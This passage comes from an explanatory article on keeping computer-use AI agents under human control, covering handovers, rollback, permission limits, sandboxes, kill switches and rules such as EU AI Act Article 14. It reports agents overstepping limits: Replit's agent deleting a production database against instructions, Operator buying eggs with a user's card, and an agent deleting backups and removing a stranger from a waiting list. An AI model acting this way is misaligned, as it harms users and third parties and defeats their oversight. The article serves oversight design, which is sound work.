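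An agent's request to take over can also confuse users. While making slides, Operator repeatedly asked users to take over to sign in to Google Slides. Some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves, and one complained that it was "throwing the job back at me". A button labelled "Sign in, then hand back" would probably have helped.

The software also has to support handing control back to the agent. If the user deletes a slide while she is in control, the agent has to look at the presentation again before it continues. Otherwise, it may act on an outdated view of the screen and put the slide back or edit the wrong one.

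A related control is "watch mode", in which the agent works on sensitive sites, such as banking or email, only under the user's direct supervision. Feng and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee the user is paying attention, and compare it to requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

### Checkpoints and rollback

If a mistake gets through all of this, the user needs to undo it. The simplest method is to save a copy of the files before the agent starts and restore it if the work goes wrong.

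The backup copy has to be stored somewhere the agent can't access. PocketOS had backups, but the token that let the agent delete the database also let it delete the backups.

Restoring a copy also removes all the work done since it was saved. Suppose the system saves a checkpoint at 9:00, the agent makes a mistake at 9:20, and the user adds two paragraphs to the same document at 9:25. If she goes back to 9:00, she loses her own paragraphs and 20 minutes of the agent's good work. More frequent checkpoints reduce this loss. Undoing only the bad action would be better, but later actions may depend on it. Google Cloud has suggested "agent undo stacks", which bundle related actions so that a user can reverse them together.

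A checkpoint can't reverse changes made outside the system that saved it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was exploring a booking system and removed another member, who had no connection to the agent or its user, from a waiting list. When the user asked it to undo this, the agent reported that it couldn't restore the person's place.

Agents can avoid some of these problems by choosing actions that are easier to reverse. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents write drafts instead of sending messages, do a dry run first and move files to a recycle bin instead of erasing them. The user can then look at a nearly complete result before it affects anyone.

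When an agent's action can't simply be undone, someone has to choose how to repair the damage. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a study in which 230 people with programming skills compared pairs of recovery plans for an agent that had caused harm. They judged how comprehensive, focused and fast each plan was, how likely it was to succeed, and whether it would cause further harm. These criteria can conflict. If an agent has shared a confidential file, removing the link takes seconds, but finding and warning everyone who opened it could take days.

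Zhu and colleagues recommend that the person and the agent share the work of repair. They base this mainly on one study of conversational agents that misunderstood people's wording, in which users preferred that both sides adapt. Sharing the work is a sensible way to fix a misunderstanding, but the study is weak evidence about how to restore a deleted drive. In that case, the user might reasonably want the agent to do nothing more until she understands what happened.

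### Limits on permissions

The most dependable way to stop an agent from deleting a database is to give it an account that can't delete databases. This limit works even if nobody is watching and the agent has misunderstood its task.

A company founder told Replit's coding agent not to change anything, but it deleted the production database. If he had given it read-only access, the command would have failed. A journalist asked Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. Without access to the card, it could only have given him a list.

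Permissions fail when they allow more than people realise, as the PocketOS token did. Companies also forget to withdraw permissions that an agent no longer needs. Wang and colleagues found 44 incidents in which access or authority granted for one purpose gradually extended to others. Permissions that expire after each task would prevent some of these incidents, but users would have to keep granting them again.

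A narrow permission also allows bad uses along with good ones. An agent that tidies folders needs permission to move files, and it can move the wrong ones. If its owner removes every permission the agent could use to do harm, it may no longer be useful.

A sandbox avoids part of this problem by giving the agent a closed-off copy of the working environment, where it can change and delete things without affecting the originals. The user still needs to check the results and decide which to bring out. Feng and colleagues want interfaces to show whether the sandbox is intact, for instance whether any activity has leaked out of it, but few products do. A sandbox is less useful for an agent that books flights or answers emails, because those tasks have to affect things outside it.

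Users can also set rules about when an agent must ask before acting. These rules are more flexible than fixed permissions, but the software has to enforce them. A rule like "ask before anything important" leaves the agent to decide what is important.

### What laws and guidance ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The requirement for a safe state matters because stopping immediately isn't always safe, as the example of the half-moved folder shows.

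These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for those used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Many agents will remain outside Article 14 even then. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that tidies a personal inbox would not.

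The 2026 Singapore Consensus covers agents more directly, though it isn't binding. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. Its companion report on agents lists interruptibility among ten principles. Under this principle, people should be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the controls for doing this.

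The report recommends that developers build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning process and offer milder measures, such as slowing the agent down or isolating it. The organisation that deploys the agent should decide when to use them, and whoever controls the agent's environment should reverse its effects where necessary. Singapore's regulator likewise recommends that the kill switch for OpenClaw, the program in the inbox case, run on a separate system that the agent can't alter.

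No organisation can follow the principle literally, because nobody can unsend an email or recover a lost place on a waiting list. It can come close only by delaying such actions or requiring approval before an agent takes them.

Feng and colleagues think governments should regulate agents' interfaces, much as several already require marketing emails to include an unsubscribe button. They would start with features that companies have little commercial reason to add, such as showing the state of a sandbox, and have independent evaluators check that each control works as expected.

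Checking that an agent has a stop button doesn't show whether people can use it effectively. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether people detect a problem, how well and how quickly they intervene, how much mental effort it takes, and whether they recover from the problem. A tester could start a mass deletion on a copy of someone's inbox, ask an ordinary user to stop it from her phone, and count the emails she can't get back.
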